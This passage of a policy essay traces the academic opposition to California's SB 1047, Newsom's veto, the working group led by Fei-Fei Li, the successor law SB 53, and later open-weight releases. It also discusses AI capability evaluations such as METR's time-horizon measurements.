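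Lofgren's statement about the evidence was reasonable when she wrote it, but it is now out of date for cyberattacks, because models acquired a serious offensive ability within about two years of the bill's passage. Bengio and colleagues, who spoke of years rather than decades, forecast this better than those who treated dangerous capabilities as hypothetical. But they also warned of catastrophes, and a successful attack on a test network does not show how likely those are.

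### The limits of the tests

The AISI result also counts against a blanket claim that capability assessment is unscientific. The range separated one generation of models from the next, and a successful network takeover demonstrates that a model is capable of one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because better tools or more time might have led to success. Now that two models solve Zero Energy every time, the range can no longer show which is stronger or what more either could do.

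In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025 on the earlier tasks.

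Having people complete the tasks for comparison becomes more expensive as the tasks get longer. METR had to estimate how long some of the new ones would take a person, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did much worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor, whose paper Lofgren had cited and who is about to join Berkeley as a professor, welcomed the more open-ended tests but said much more work was needed. A single score for "capability" can therefore mislead, which gives the UC signers some justification for putting the word in quotation marks.

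Neither AISI nor METR measured the probability of a catastrophe. Estimating it from the Zero Energy result would require knowing how many people with access to such a model want to cause mass harm, how often its safeguards would stop them, how well a network monitored by staff would resist an attack, and how much damage an intruder could do. Some of these figures depend on how a company releases the model. AISI's test without safeguards better represents a model with published weights, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. For a model that stays on a company's servers, the test probably overstates what most attackers could do.

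The new evidence does not settle whether a law should have relied on such tests in 2024. A test that finds a dangerous ability gives a regulator something definite to act on, and SB 1047 relied partly on such findings. But the bill also required developers to judge the remaining risk when their tests found nothing or gave mixed results. Lofgren's complaint about immature evaluations was strongest in those cases, because a failed attack in a test is weak evidence that a model is safe.

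## Did the letters affect the bill or the law that followed?

Opponents of SB 1047 used the UC statement within days, but there is no direct evidence that it changed the bill or the governor's decision. Newsom did not mention it in his veto message, and neither did Lofgren and Eshoo in their letter to the Assembly speaker. Fei-Fei Li had the clearest influence of the academic opponents, which she gained after the veto, when Newsom asked her to help design a replacement.

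### How opponents used the statement

On 9 August CalChamber quoted what the signers had written about open models and risk forecasting. Its 21 August news release was mainly about an analysis by Encina Advisors, which predicted that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state if the bill passed. The release mentioned the signers near the end, after Li, Lofgren and Pelosi. It listed their campuses and linked to their statement but left out their arguments, including their concern about access to open models.

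The coalition that wrote to Newsom on 27 August mentioned the academics in only half a sentence of its letter, which R Street Institute published. It cited their opposition as a sign of how unpopular the bill was among California technologists. By contrast, it quoted the eight House Democrats who had written to Newsom on 15 August and linked to their letter.

When it mentioned the academics, the coalition linked only to Context Fund's collection of criticism. Chris Lengerich, Context Fund's founder, sent Newsom the same link in a message he wrote "on behalf of the CA scientific and startup community" on the veto petition, the *Open Letter*. Anyone in the governor's office who opened it would have found two sentences from the UC letter among about two dozen quotations, many from investors, founders and politicians. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, in which other opponents celebrated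 the veto, listed Lengerich among the people instrumental in defeating the bill, along with the venture capitalist Martin Casado and Yann LeCun.

The legislature's policy committees had analysed the bill in the spring and in June, before the statement existed. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote later, on 19 August. The letter that House Science Committee Democrats published mentions consulting "academia" in general, but the two members based their conclusion largely on the advice of the committee's staff.

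The statement may have added some pressure on Wiener to amend the bill, but he had other reasons to act. His amendments of 15 August came about a week after the statement, and some of them addressed concerns that the signers had probably shared. Bustamante, in a note for a European legal bulletin, attributed the amendments to advice from industry. Anthropic had proposed substantial changes, and after Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Wiener had also begun to narrow the shutdown requirement for open-source developers before the UC researchers signed the statement.

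### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then approved the amended text by 30 to 9. Only one senator had voted against it in May. OpenAI, Pelosi and eight other House Democrats had criticised the bill over the summer, so nobody can credit the extra votes against it to a particular letter. The Assembly majority was six votes short of the 54 needed to override a veto, which left the outcome to Newsom.

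Newsom came closest to the signers' language on 17 September, at a technology conference in San Francisco. The law firm Covington & Burling quoted him as worrying about "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), he was also weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. The UC signers had complained of chilling effects on open models and of "hypothetical" benefits.

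But so had other people. The veto petition, last updated the day before he spoke, warned that the bill would stifle open-source development and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment. In her letter of 7 August, Lofgren had contrasted hypothetical with demonstrable risks, which is closer to Newsom's wording than anything in the published extracts from the UC statement. She also had better access to him. A photograph in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) shows them sitting together at the Democratic National Convention a few days after she and her colleagues asked him to veto the bill, though this does not prove that she persuaded him.

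Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) did not mention open models. His main objection was that the bill classified models by their size and cost rather than their use. He argued that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous and escape the rules, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

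The point about small models has some merit, since a cheap model built for biology could in principle do more harm than a large general one. The point about use is a weaker objection to this bill, because a customer can still ask a general model for help with a weapon even if the company sells it as a writing assistant.

Neither point appears in the published extracts from the UC statement. Other opponents did ask the state to regulate uses. Surya Ganguli of Stanford did so on the veto petition, and the 27 August coalition objected that the bill regulated "model development instead of misuse". Newsom's worry about small models conflicted with the signers' interests, because if legislators had responded by lowering the thresholds, they would have moved the rules closer to the models that universities can afford to train.

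Newsom and the signers agreed most on evidence. He wrote that state regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and that SB 1047 lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. The signers had called the forecasting unscientific. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also explicitly rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, while the UC letter in Context Fund's collection had called the problems "questionably real".

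They also shared a concern for California's position in the industry. Newsom opened by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. CalChamber had used the same figure in August and credited it to Forbes. Newsom could have taken it from Forbes too, so the shared figure isn't evidence that he used the chamber's material.

### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop guardrails for powerful models. KQED noted that Li had opposed the bill. Li led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, dean of UC Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. None of the three had signed the veto petition.

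Newsom's appointments gave academics a much larger role in the next bill than the letters had in SB 1047. They also put a critic of SB 1047 in a position to recommend regulation. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the report endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they are doing about risk and others can check it.

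Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and he rewrote it to follow the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Matsui (2025), a California congresswoman, cited Newsom's signing message in a letter opposing federal limits on state AI laws.

### What SB 53 changed

SB 53 also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom accepted a computing threshold in 2025 after criticising one in 2024. The two bills differ in what they require of developers that cross the threshold.

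| Issue | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down covered models it controls | No requirement to keep that ability |
| Testing | Tests before release; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer publishes how it assesses and reduces risk, and follows its own plan |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Liability | Penalties and damages for violations linked to harm | Penalties for breaking the law's own rules; no new liability for harm |
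| Financial threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
| CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster, if funded | Plan for a public cluster, if funded |

The shutdown provision had caused much argument in 2024. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed only that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The committee stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require developers to maintain that ability.

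For a company deciding whether to publish a $150 million model, the change in liability matters more. Under SB 1047, it would have had to judge whether a court would later find the release unreasonable. Under SB 53, it has to report its risk assessment and can then publish the weights. The July text even covered releases that the developer itself thought would pose a catastrophic risk, and required it to explain its reasons for going ahead. Some legal risk remains, because ordinary negligence law still applies and a frank report could help someone who sues after an accident, but SB 53 adds no penalty for what third parties do with the weights.

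Under the July text, a developer had to publish a report when it "deployed" a model, which meant making it available for others to use, modify or copy. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model did not count as deployment. A company could therefore have shared weights with a Berkeley lab for safety testing without publishing a report. As with SB 1047, though, this would have helped only the labs that companies chose to work with.

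SB 53 does not cover university labs because of its computing threshold. The revenue threshold alone would not exempt them all, since a university such as Stanford takes in far more than $500 million a year. The 2024 signers thought SB 1047's exemptions for open models were insufficient, probably in part because a regulator could later change the thresholds. The July 2025 text of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power to redefine which developers the law covered, but legislators removed it. They also dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later attributed these changes to opponents' concerns. In July the committee had listed those opponents as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and a coalition that included CalChamber,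 but no group of academics.

CalCompute survived, with a direct role for universities. Under the July text, the consortium planning the cluster would have 14 members, four of them from UC, other academic research institutions and national laboratories. The consortium had to make reasonable efforts to place the cluster within UC, which could accept private donations for it. A plan was due by 1 January 2027, but the cluster would start only if the legislature paid for it. Even a working cluster would not give researchers the weights of a company's model.

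The accounts of the 2024 statement name no signers, so it is unclear whether the researchers behind it thought SB 53 had answered their objections. Wiener's office quoted two people from Berkeley in favour of SB 53: Stuart Russell, who had also backed SB 1047, and Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative there. It quoted none of the eight people with UC affiliations who had signed the veto petition.

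### Open-weight releases since the veto

California companies continued to publish model weights in 2025. Meta released its first Llama 4 models in April. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below its own threshold for high risk. SB 1047 would have required a similar test, but only for models trained with much more computation. OpenAI reported that training the bigger gpt-oss model took about 2.1 million hours on high-end chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is at most 8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the bill's threshold.

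Meta became more cautious about open-sourcing its models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. He also told investors that sharing the largest models might mainly help competitors. By then, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 ten months earlier and had not yet signed SB 53.

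The signers' prediction about how companies would respond to SB 1047 remains untested because the law never took effect. The gpt-oss release was therefore not subject to it, and Zuckerberg had commercial and safety reasons to withhold weights without any such law. Releases since January 2026 don't test the prediction either, because SB 53 lacks the liability that was supposed to deter companies. A fair test would require a developer that faced SB 1047's penalties for publishing a model above the 10²⁶ threshold.
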